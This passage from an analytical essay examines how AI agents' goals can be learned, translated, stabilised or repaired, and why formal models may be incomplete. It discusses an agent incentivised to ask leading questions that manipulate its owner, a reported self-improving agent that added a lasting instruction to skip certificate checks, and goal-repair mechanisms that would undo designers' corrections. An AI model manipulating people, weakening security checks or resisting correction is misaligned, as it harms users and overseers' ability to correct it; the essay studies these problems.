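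This exception is hard to justify. Suppose that a second button prevents Marian's only brush from dissolving overnight. If she doesn't press it, she is clearly irrational on Monday. Leaving either button alone has the same effect on the wall, and she knows this when she decides. The two cases differ only if she wants the wall to be blue *as long as she wants it to be*, and most people who want to paint a wall do not mean that. Even if she were not irrational at any single moment, she might be irrational over the whole period. Andreou (2023) discusses the general idea, which comes from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum. It would answer the timing problem, though neither of them presents it as an answer.

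In the formal model, the two sides differ over which failures count. A realistic agent scores every future step with its present utility function, even steps at which it would have a different one. By that standard, Tuesday's unpainted wall already counts against leaving the button alone on Monday. The exception counts only failures at goals the agent has at the time. If Marian abandons her goal, she has no such failures, but if she keeps it, she may run out of paint. An agent that tried to minimise these failures would therefore have a reason to give up every goal it might fail to achieve. This comes close to the hedonistic agent, and a participant in the discussion drew the same comparison with Theorem 14. Southan answered that the argument neither assumes that agents seek satisfaction nor predicts that they will change their goals.

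The objection does identify a premise Omohundro's argument needs, that the agent judges the future by its present goal even where it will no longer have that goal. Everitt and colleagues arrived at the same condition mathematically. In the discussion, Southan found it plausible that people will build AI systems that meet it, but pointed out that the argument would not then cover every possible superintelligence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to reach a more moderate conclusion, that instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve an agent's desires, even if those desires are selected at random. This bias allows exceptions, such as agents whose goals favour change, and designers can create such goals on purpose.

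## Formal models of goals that change

Suppose a software agent has the task of writing fast code. It learns that its owner cares about speed on old phones, and starts testing its programs on them. Later it moves to hardware that runs thousands of operations at once, where it needs a new measure of speed because it can no longer tell which program will finish first by counting steps. Later still, it rewrites its evaluation routine and comes to prefer readable code. These changes need different mathematics, although an observer might call each one a change of goal. When the agent finds out about the phones, it learns more about a goal that stays the same. When it finds a new measure of speed, it translates the goal into a new model of the world. It replaces the goal only when it switches to readable code.

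*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It classifies systems by the deepest thing they change, which may be a local rule of action, a rule that controls such rules, or the criterion the system uses to evaluate results. A system can change even its criterion without any representation of what it is changing.

### Learning about a fixed goal

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed building agents that do not know their utility function at the start and have to learn it. As the online article *value learning* explains, he wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, where an agent may maximise its rewards without achieving what its designers value. Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule $P(U \mid h)$ that gives each function $U$ a probability in the light of the history $h$. After the history $h_t$, it chooses the action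 $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_t, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

where $h$ runs over the complete histories that could follow. In words, the agent scores each possible future with the utility functions that would then seem likely, and weights that score by the probability of the future.

The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver its owner's sandwich to the office or to the owner's home. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner wants it at the office, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to the office is then worth 0.6. If asking the owner reduces the value by 0.1 but reveals where the owner wants the sandwich, asking first is worth 0.9, so the drone will ask, although nobody programmed it to ask questions.

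The drone's goal does not change when it hears the answer. The inner sum in the formula gives every history a single number, so it is itself a utility function, and the designers fixed it when they chose the pool and the rule. Because learning is part of this goal, the agent has no incentive to switch learning off.

A badly chosen rule also gives the drone an incentive to influence the owner's answer. Suppose that asking carries no penalty, that deliveries to the owner's home fail half the time, and that the rule treats whatever the owner answers as what the owner wants. A neutral question has an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A leading question that always gets the answer "office" has a value of 1, so the drone will ask the leading question.

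A better rule would treat the owner's wish as a fact that existed before the question. An answer that the drone was certain to get is no evidence about that fact, so the probability of "office" would stay at 0.6 and the leading question would be worth only 0.6. In general, an agent cannot steer its learning in a preferred direction if its actions cannot change the probability it will later give each utility function, averaged over what it may observe. The leading question violates this condition under the first rule, because it is certain to raise the probability of "office" from 0.6 to 1.

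Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, established conditions under which agents have a reason to manipulate their own learning, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. One way to make an agent indifferent is to compensate it for the less valuable answer. If the drone received a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer was "home", both answers would be worth 1, and it would have no reason either to ask a leading question or to avoid one.

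In value learning, designers specify what counts as evidence for a goal instead of specifying the goal itself. This is often easier, but the agent never revises the rule for what counts as evidence, and it cannot learn a goal that is missing from its set of candidate goals.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

A utility function may also refer to things that the agent later stops believing in. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer use the old definition to judge how good a state is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects in the agent's model.

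His solution is a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U \circ \phi$, so the agent translates a new state into old terms and then applies $U$. The map can be probabilistic, so that a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

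To find $\phi$, de Blanc adapts bisimulation, the notion of equivalence that computer scientists use for interacting programs. Let $\psi$ be a second map, from old states to new ones. One can predict the effect of a step in the new model indirectly, by translating the present state into the old model with $\phi$, predicting the step there, and translating the result back with $\psi$. If the maps are good, this roughly agrees with what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, with $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ for the effect of action $x$ in the old and new models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ for what the agent sees in each state,

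$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1,$$

and the same should hold with the models exchanged. De Blanc added up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and had a program search for the maps with the smallest total. The best result of ten runs was this version of $\phi$:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to |
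|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second (probability 0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

The left and right ends of the old model match those of the new one, and the new middle square corresponds about half to the old second square and half to the old third. The old utilities, from left to right, were $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. Translating them with $\phi$ gives $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

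Other goals translate less obviously. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third square, its old utilities would have been $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and its new ones $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$. It would now prefer the fourth square, because it is next to the right end, as the third used to be. This follows from de Blanc's requirement that only the structure of the models should matter, not the labels of the states. If the programmer had chosen the third square because a lamp hangs three squares from the left end, the agent would go to the wrong place.

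De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. He suggests that programmers might list many possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would have a complete utility function from the start, and changing models would just be learning under a fixed goal. However, this covers only the listed models, and the scientific revolutions that worry Totschnig would probably produce models that nobody had thought to include.

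### Metagoals

Both approaches leave something fixed, either a rule of evidence or a method of translation. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, considers systems that may rewrite even their top-level goals. He doubts that designers could protect a goal by making part of the code unchangeable, because the rest of the system may find ways around that part or persuade somebody to change it. He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its goals should change. These can aim either for goal stability, which keeps the top-level goals roughly the same, or for "moderated goal evolution", which lets them change only gradually.

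The mathematics concerns fixed points. Let $F$ be the function that takes a system's present condition $x$ to its condition after one round of self-modification. A fixed point is a condition that a further round leaves alone, so that $F(x) = x$. If $d$ measures distance, $F$ is a contraction when there is a number $c < 1$ such that

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\, d(x, y) \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

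By the contraction mapping theorem, such a function on a suitable space has exactly one fixed point, and applying $F$ repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point.

For example, let $w$ be the weight that the coding agent gives to speed, with the remaining weight on readability. Suppose that each round of self-modification applies $F(w) = 0.8w + 0.1$. An agent that starts out caring only about speed has the weights 1, 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on. One that starts out caring only about readability has the weights 0, 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on. Both sequences approach 0.5.

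A contraction therefore stabilises a system's goal without necessarily preserving the goal it started with. These two agents begin with opposite goals and end with the same one. A contraction preserves the original goal only if the designers make that goal the fixed point. The function $F(w) = w$, which is not a contraction, preserves every starting goal, but also every accidental error.

Goertzel also uses the theorems of Brouwer and Schauder, which make weaker assumptions. Brouwer's theorem implies that any continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has a fixed point, and Schauder's extends the result to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Neither theorem guarantees that the system will reach the fixed point. For example, the function $F(w) = 1 - w$ has a fixed point at 0.5, but an agent that starts at 1 will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A system with a metagoal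 of this kind would have to search for an approximate fixed point, which is a state that one round of self-modification barely changes. Goertzel expects such a system to move towards its target in larger leaps and to need to understand itself better.

Goertzel applies these theorems to probability distributions over the system's possible states, so a system can count as "stable" even if its goal keeps changing. For example, an agent that tosses a coin every morning to choose between speed and readability as its goal has the same distribution every day. A useful metagoal would have to require a distribution concentrated around one goal. He says he only roughly sketches the proofs, so these results are better read as design proposals than as guarantees.

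### Stored, stable and possessed goals

In more recent work, Goertzel asks what would happen if someone deleted the explicit statement of a system's goal. He argues that if a language model's goal is a sentence in its prompt, deleting the sentence removes the goal, and that the model would have pursued the opposite goal just as readily. A person's honesty is different because it also depends on habits, relationships and memories of how lying has hurt them. If the person lost the explicit principle, they would probably rebuild a similar one from these.

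*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can have a goal. A goal is *stored* if the system contains a sentence that expresses it. It is *stable* if some constraint keeps the system's deliberate self-modifications from drifting away from it. It is *possessed* if the system's ordinary processes, such as reasoning and memory consolidation, would restore it after damage. The restored goal must have roughly the same function and control behaviour again, so recovering the sentence alone is not enough.

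Goertzel makes this precise with a "dial" that measures how far the system is from holding the goal securely, much as a drive measures an animal's distance from its set point. The dial is at zero when the goal is intact and in control. A system possesses the goal if its normal operation tends to turn the dial back towards zero, and if damage turns the dial up only in proportion to its size, so that a small injury cannot have an enormous effect.

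According to Goertzel, a technical paper with the same main title proves that a system possesses a goal in this sense exactly when such a dial exists, and that the expected recovery time can serve as the dial. It also proves an upper limit on drift for systems whose repairs keep pace with their changes. The paper includes instructions for building repair rules into his Hyperon software. One rule re-derives a missing goal from the memories that support it, and another reconnects a goal that has lost its influence on decisions. Goertzel concludes that a system never held one definite value if different orders of repair could produce different values.

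Goertzel published the essay before the experiments had been run. He proposes copying an agent into a sandbox, deleting the statement of a goal or some of the memories behind it, and recording how long the goal takes to recover. This would give each value a "regenerative depth", the kinds and amount of damage from which it can recover. One could test this measure by checking whether it predicts recovery from kinds of damage not used to calculate it. Goertzel believes that his OmegaClaw agents already possess goals, because their goals pervade a long-term memory that guides what they do, but this is a prediction until such measurements are made.

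Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, comes closest to a deletion test. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with a file describing the agent's character. The original file called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version called for decisive answers with few caveats. Under the edited file, the agent built up memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style:

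| Condition | Decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original file, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited file, no memories | 7.0 |
| Edited file, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived was $(5.4 - 2.0)/(7.0 - 2.0) = 0.68$, so deleting the stated goal left most of the behaviour in place. But the experiment was small, and the agent may just have been following the preferences of users it remembered. Showing that the edited file mattered would also require testing an agent that had met the same users under the original file. The experiment also did not test whether the agent would rewrite its file to match its behaviour, which would be better evidence of a deleted goal returning.

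### How much drift can repair absorb?

Even a system that repairs its goals may change them faster than it can repair them. Let $d_n$ be the distance from the intended goal after the $n$th change. Suppose that repair between changes leaves at most a fraction 0.8 of the distance, and each change adds at most 0.1. Then

$$d_{n+1} \le 0.8\, d_n + 0.1.$$

If a system starts at a distance of zero, its largest possible distances after successive changes are 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on. However many changes there are, the distance never exceeds $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$, because at 0.5, repair removes exactly the 0.1 that the next change can add. A system that starts further away than 0.5 comes back towards 0.5 or below.

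The result depends on repair offsetting the distance that changes add. If repair could remove only 0.08 per round, however large the distance was, the distance could grow by 0.02 with every change and reach 1 after fifty changes, though no single change would look alarming. Goertzel therefore wants a checkpoint, or "gate", to compare the size of each proposed change with the system's current capacity for repair. The gate might accept a change from a system in good condition and refuse the same change from one that has not yet recovered from earlier damage.

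The system needs both the gate and the repair process. The gate cannot stop gradual losses from forgetting or corrupted files, so repair has to correct them. But repair relies on stored memories, and without a gate, one approved change can destroy them. More time for repair allows larger changes. If repair runs twice between changes, it leaves $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of the distance, and each change can then add up to 0.18 without raising the limit above 0.5. An attacker could also weaken repair by cutting its resources. If repair left 0.95 of the distance instead of 0.8, the limit would rise to 2 without anyone changing the goal directly.

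### Measuring drift during self-improvement

These calculations assume that somebody can measure the distance between two goals. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure something similar while the language model Qwen3-8B repeatedly improved its answers to 189 tasks. There were 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, and up to 20 rounds per task. Their Goal Drift Index compares the latest answer with the first:

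$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

The four terms measure changes in the answer's meaning, in the statistical distribution of answers, in layout and length, and in wording. The researchers calibrated the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 on 18 tasks. The mean index was 0.335. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics but only 3.8% in truthfulness, where the model also broke explicit constraints 170 times, mostly by making things up.

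The index measures changes in answers, which are weak evidence of changes in goals. A model that corrects a wrong solution to a mathematics problem will score as drifting even if its goal was always to find the right answer. The index may also show no drift when a model's goal has changed to maximising its score, because the model may keep writing in the same way. The average is low partly because the program stopped working on a task once its index passed the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the process without safeguards for comparison, and they give conflicting figures for how many tasks converged (91.5% and 27.5%). They acknowledge that the index may not reveal misalignment already present in the first version.

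*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), found that studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedure focus more on gains in ability than on whether the systems keep to their constraints. The survey describes one experiment that did examine this, by Roesner and Kohno on hyperagents. It included tasks on websites with self-signed security certificates, and the meta agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean set of tasks.

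### A stable goal can be a bad one

The inherited instruction was harmful, yet it survived many rounds of self-modification, as a theory of stable goals requires. The mathematics of fixed points and repair does not specify what the goal is. If a cruel goal and a kind one have the same repair process, they have the same limit on drift. Goertzel accepts that whether a goal persists and whether it is good are separate questions.

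A reader of Goertzel's essay objected more specifically that the dial measures only movement away from the present goal, so it cannot be used to tell damage from a justified correction. Suppose that designers correct a mistake in an agent's goal by moving the goal 0.3. If each round of repair leaves 0.8 of any displacement, only about 0.03 of the correction will remain after ten rounds. The better the agent is at repairing its goal, the faster it will undo the correction. To make the correction last, the designers would have to change the memories and connections from which the agent rebuilds its goal, so that repair restores the corrected goal instead of the old one. Another reader pointed out that repairing one value may damage others, and the system may then be unable to return to its original condition.

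The gate does not solve this problem. It compares the size of a change with the capacity for repair, so somebody still has to supply a standard for judging whether the change is an improvement.

### Which preferences should judge a change?

The obvious ways to judge a change in preferences are by the preferences before it and by those after it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model for comparing the two. It extends the standard decision problem by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what an AI system does. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

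In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a believer for the next step, and leaving him alone makes him a sceptic again. As a sceptic, Bob gives 10 to a step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to one in which it shows him a theory. As a believer, he gives −100 and 100. If Bob starts as a sceptic and the run lasts five steps, the totals are:

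| Whose judgement counts | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Bob at the end | 50 | 500 |

If we judge by Bob's initial preferences, it is best to leave him alone. If we judge each step by his preferences at the time, the first theory counts against the plan because he dislikes it, but his approval once he is a believer soon outweighs this. The theories do even better if we judge the whole run by his final preferences, since he then also approves of the step he disliked at the time.

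Judging by initial preferences looks best here only because Bob starts as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, it would mean showing him theories forever, and turning him back if he later became a sceptic by chance. Nor does it always prevent change. Derek, in another of their examples, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. Judged by his initial preferences, he should be pushed into poetry and kept there.

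Everitt and colleagues describe a realistic agent, which also judges outcomes by its initial preferences, and a hedonistic agent, which judges each step by the preferences it has at that step. They ask what such agents would do, whereas Carroll and colleagues ask what a system ought to do.

A more cautious standard permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This protects Bob from anything that either version of him would consider worse than inaction. But the sceptic objects to every theory and the believer wants them all, so the standard allows only inaction, whichever version of Bob comes first. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

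A standard could also come from outside both sets of preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can put a person in that condition to find out, and someone still has to decide which idealised version of the person counts.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics may not contain enough information to identify the right standard. In their example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to encourage her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the encouragement and wants more. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, with encouragement in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences but Diana's later ones. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can agree with both judgments.

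The model may leave out something relevant, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false, which is a good reason to record more about each case. But somebody has to decide that truth matters before the model can include it. Carroll and colleagues prove that a utility function over complete histories can express any standard someone chooses, but the formalism does not determine which standard to use.

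### Goals that change while software runs

Engineers who build software that changes its goals have to choose a standard, at least implicitly. In *Goal Controller Synthesis for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Calinescu and Nunes Rodrigues (2023) designed a controller for a robot that maintains hospital rooms. The robot can clean a floor thoroughly or more simply, and sterilise the whole room or only the bathroom. If one version of a task is impossible, it switches to another. Each basic task had a 90% chance of success. A program took 17.9 seconds to calculate the policy with the highest utility at a cost of no more than 25, and it determined every possible switch before the robot started work. The robot changes its immediate goals, but the utilities that rank them stay the same.

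Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, want software to revise some of its values during operation. In their example, aviation law sets limits that an environmental monitoring drone may never cross. Within those limits, the acceptable disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season or local opinion, and may change over the drone's lifetime. Designers would specify how the drone learns about such preferences and negotiates between people who disagree, but not the result. This resembles value learning with many owners, and the result would depend heavily on the rule for resolving disagreements. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

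In *La VIDA*, Addison (2026) tested an agent that adjusts its motivations over its working life. The agent chooses goals that are useful and fit its current motivations, and its experience of pursuing them gradually changes those motivations. Experiments compared versions with and without the motivation system by the average utility of the goals they achieved, and the results suggested that motivated agents pursue more useful goals. A fair comparison requires a measure of usefulness that does not change with the agent's motivations.

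## The argument that no formal model can be complete

Models of changing goals always fix something in advance. The value-learning agent has a pool of possible utility functions, and the hospital robot has a list of tasks. Some biologists, philosophers and computer scientists argue that no such list can be complete for an organism, because an organism keeps creating new possibilities that nobody can state before they arise. In their view, a formal model will eventually leave out something that matters to the organism, because it covers only the possibilities its author has allowed for.

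### Accidents and vague instructions

The 1994 report describes how contingency leads some biologists to doubt that their subject can have a mathematical theory. Accidents helped determine the course of evolution, so nobody could have derived the worm from the laws of physics. Gaveau and colleagues take this worry seriously, but see it as a reason to widen the idea of a theory. Contingency alone is a weak objection. A model of a die covers every throw without predicting any of them, because it lists the six possible results. Accidents make such a model incomplete only if they can produce a result that is not on the list.

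Vague specification is a harder problem than partial specification. A car order form with the colour left blank shows what remains to be decided, but a vague specification does not. For example, courts work out what the legal rule "take reasonable care" requires in each new case, and their decisions affect how later courts read it. Gaveau and colleagues remark that one can sensibly ask for an independent review of a judge's opinion, but not for a "proof of correctness". They think that the specifications an organism follows are more precise than laws but vaguer than an engineer's, and that the organism decides what they mean as it acts. They suspect that nobody could express such specifications precisely enough to give them to an algorithm.

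Language models contradict this last claim. The hyperagents start from one line of ordinary English, and a coding agent can act on an instruction to write "readable" code even though we have no definition of readable code. The instruction is vague, but the program turns its string of characters into actions by calculation, so applying a vague rule evidently does not require a non-algorithmic mechanism.

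### Does choice follow a fixed procedure?

Gaveau and colleagues also believe that organisms do not mainly run fixed procedures when they evaluate their options and choose. They call this non-algorithmicity and distinguish it from the claim that no algorithm can predict what an organism will do. For example, a computer can calculate a planet's orbit even though the planet does not calculate it. They hold the first view "strongly" and offer the second "quite tentatively". They suggest that predicting an organism may be more like one person predicting what another will do than like predicting the motion of particles.

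Their most concrete argument is about a robot whose controller is a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer Turing used to define computation. At each step, the controller reads a symbol and looks up its next move in a table, and it gets stuck if the table has no entry. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever get stuck. Gaveau and colleagues infer that the robot probably couldn't recognise that its controller was stuck, and so couldn't use its sensors and motors to get it moving again.

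This inference fails because the undecidable question is whether the controller will *ever* get stuck, and a single look at the table shows whether it is stuck *now*. A controller could also calculate for ever without reaching a decision, but engineers handle this with a timer that interrupts it. Gaveau and colleagues admit that they have "nothing remotely like a 'proof'" that such a robot could not be autonomous.

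Undecidability does limit prediction, even for programs. For any program $P$, we can build an agent that runs $P$ and replaces its own utility function if and only if $P$ finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether it will change its goal. Yet "changes its goal" is exactly defined here as replacing the utility function, so a notion can have an exact definition even when no algorithm can decide in every case whether it applies.

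In remarks that the 1994 report reprints, the logician Kurt Gödel made a related point about the universal Turing machine, which can run any program. He wrote that one might call the complete description of its behaviour infinite, because no procedure predicts that behaviour and one would have to list every case. But he added that this assumes only decidable descriptions can be complete.

Mathematics can also describe processes that no algorithm predicts. Nobody can calculate when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but if the half-life is one hour, about a quarter of a large sample will be left after two hours. Gaveau and colleagues themselves point out that most mathematics of the last two centuries has not been about algorithms. If organisms are non-algorithmic, mathematics could still describe them, though perhaps not with an algorithmic model.

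### New sensors and new variables

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen used the phrase "emergence relative to a model" for cases where a natural system's behaviour departs from a model of it. Peter Cariani applied this idea to machines in his dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*. As Gaveau and colleagues summarise it, a device that does not adapt produces no emergence. A device that learns, such as a neural network, may depart from a model, but the modeller can restore the fit by adjusting the model's parameters or rules. If a device builds its own sensors, the modeller has to keep adding variables to the model.

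For example, suppose an animal judges berries by colour and size, and some small red berries are edible while others are poisonous. The animal cannot learn to tell them apart, because they do not differ in colour or size. As Cariani (1998) puts it, "no amount of computation on the provided features can correct the problem". If the animal's descendants evolve a sense of smell, they can sort berries in three dimensions instead of two, and the poisonous ones may become easy to avoid. An observer whose model includes only colour and size will see these descendants treat apparently identical berries differently, and can explain this only as chance.

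Cariani says that a device able to choose what it senses has a degree of "epistemic autonomy" from its designer. His main artificial example is an electrochemical device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. A training process controlled the growth of metal threads between platinum electrodes in a liquid. Outside vibrations passed into the liquid, and the device came to respond to sound although Pask had not built in a sound sensor. By contrast, *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors* classifies virtually all trainable machines as only changing how they use existing features.

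The basic agent model cannot represent this kind of change as it stands. Its set of percepts is fixed, and a policy covers only histories made of those percepts. If the agent grows a new sensor, its next percept may lie outside the set, in which case the policy does not determine what the agent does. A modeller could solve this by letting a percept be a list of numbers of any length, one for each sensor. This allows new sensors but does not determine what they will respond to. For example, a simulation of Pask's device with no term for vibrations could run for ever without growing an ear.

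The modeller could instead describe the liquid, the threads and the vibrations in physical terms. The ear would then be a predictable or at least possible result, and so no longer emergent relative to the model. Emergence of this kind therefore shows that a particular model is incomplete. To show that every model must be incomplete, one would also have to show that no list of variables could be long enough.

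### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has tried for more than a decade to establish something like this. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he asks for all the uses of a screwdriver, which include turning a screw, opening a can of paint, wedging a door, and being tied to a stick to make a fishing spear, which can then be rented out for 5% of the catch. He argues that because the number of uses is indefinite and the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order, no algorithm can list them all or, in general, search for a new one. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014) gives a stronger version, in which the uses are infinite and "un-orderable".

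These premises do not support the conclusion. A program can list the even numbers, although there is no last one, in the sense that it will eventually reach each of them. Items also do not need a natural order to be listed. Every use that somebody can describe in English is a string of letters and spaces, and a simple program can print all such strings from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. "Open a can of paint" and "spear a fish" will both eventually appear.

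The list fails at the next step, when somebody has to remove everything that is not a use, such as gibberish or "prop up the moon". Whether a screwdriver can spear a fish depends on the stick, the fish and the person's skill, and renting out the spear requires customers. Some uses depend on things that do not exist yet. The program would have printed "open the battery compartment of a toy" in 1700, but nobody could have recognised this as a use. The difficulty is saying in advance what will count as a use. Totschnig raised a similar difficulty about goals, whose meaning depends on concepts that an agent may later revise.

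Later versions of the argument are meant to exclude mathematics altogether. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) appeals to the axiom of extensionality, which states that two sets are equal if and only if they have the same members. It argues that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, so nobody can prove that the two collections of uses are identical. It concludes that neither set theory nor any mathematics based on it applies to uses. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, similarly conclude that no set-based theory can deduce how the living world will evolve.

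The axiom defines when two sets are equal, but does not require that anyone can check whether they are. Mathematicians work with sets that no program can list, such as the set of all programs that never finish. One can also compare sets without listing them. For example, an engine block can serve as a tractor chassis and a screwdriver can't, so their sets of uses differ.

*Emergence of Organisms* points out that one cannot deduce from an engine block's use as a chassis that it could crack open a coconut. Noema's *Emergence Is Not Engineering* gives a biological example. Water got into a lungfish's lungs, and the ratio of air to water let the fish detect its buoyancy. The lung later became a swim bladder, which nobody could have deduced from its use for breathing. But an engineer would start from the block's weight and hardness and the strength of a coconut shell, rather than from the block's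 other uses. Once somebody had thought of using the block on a coconut, the engineer could deduce that it would crack the shell.

A more modest version of the argument is more convincing. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, describe how a physicist chooses variables such as position and momentum, defines the space of all their possible values, and then calculates what will happen. They argue that evolution has no such space fixed in advance. A generating rule partly answers this, because the rules of grammar cover sentences that nobody has said and the rules of chemical bonding cover molecules that nobody has made. But the rules of bonding do not specify which molecules will one day serve some animal as a hormone. Gaveau and colleagues likewise expected that, in the most interesting cases, nobody could write down even a finite rule that generates the whole list.

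Affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer, can be partly formalised. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) defines an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, and uses rough sets to allow for incomplete information. Suppose that a table of tools records only length and material, so that an intact screwdriver and a cracked one have the same entry. If only the intact one can lever open a tin, a rough set classes both as possible levers and neither as a certain one. Affordances can therefore form sets, provided that somebody first decides which properties to record.

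Programs can also suggest new uses. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repurpose tools, includes instructions for generating one normal use and five emergency uses for a part of an object, with the conditions in which each would fail. This counts against the claim that no procedure can search for a new use, but not against the claim that no list of uses can be complete.

### Picking out what is relevant

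An animal has to notice which possibilities matter, without needing a complete list of them. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. The paper distinguishes a "small world", in which every problem is well defined, from the "large world" in which organisms live. A chess program has a small world of 64 squares and legal moves, whereas an animal looking for shelter has to work out which of a hillside's countless features matter.

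Jaeger and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and that relevant features share no general property an algorithm could use to recognise them. Searching for the relevant features would require first choosing where to search, which is another choice of the same kind and so leads to an infinite regress. Rules of thumb do not help, because an animal must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can apply the right one. They conclude that organisms must use some non-algorithmic process to turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones.

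The regress has the same form as the regress of priorities in the 1994 report, and it can end the same way, with something the animal does not choose. Jaeger and colleagues themselves provide an example, a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins by changing how often it alters direction. They call this an "evolved automatism" and also count it as basic relevance realization. Evolution has already selected the features to which the bacterium responds, and a short program could apply the same rule. If anything here is non-algorithmic, it must be the evolution of the rule or the self-maintenance of the cell, not the bacterium's choice of direction.

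Relevant features may also have more in common than the argument allows. One could call a feature relevant to an agent if knowing about it would increase the value of the best available policy. Learning where the owner wants the sandwich increases this value for the delivery drone, but learning the colour of the owner's front door normally doesn't. This definition covers the drone's question, a worm's smells and a banker's interest rates, which share no physical property. It fits the remark by Jaeger and colleagues that relevance depends on an organism's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. But it gives no practical way to find relevant features, because somebody has to propose a feature before anyone can calculate its value.

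Jaeger and colleagues also rely on a conjecture of Rosen's about how organisms maintain themselves. The enzymes in a cell make its other components, and other processes in the cell make the enzymes. Rosen argued that algorithmic models can never completely capture a system with this kind of loop. But a loop alone does not rule out a complete algorithmic model. The mathematician John von Neumann designed an automaton that builds a full copy of itself, including the part that does the building, and a computer can simulate it. A defender of Rosen could reply that this automaton depends on a ready-made grid of cells, while an organism makes its own parts. This difference is real, but a further argument is needed to show that no algorithm could describe a system that makes its own parts.

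Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then it leaves some true statements unproved. But the whole numbers are still well defined, and mathematicians still prove useful things about them. Jaeger and colleagues similarly accept that simulations can approximate living things, and deny only that they can capture everything about them. The Markov model of worm movement is incomplete in this way, but researchers can still use it to study crawling.

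### Programs that revise their goals

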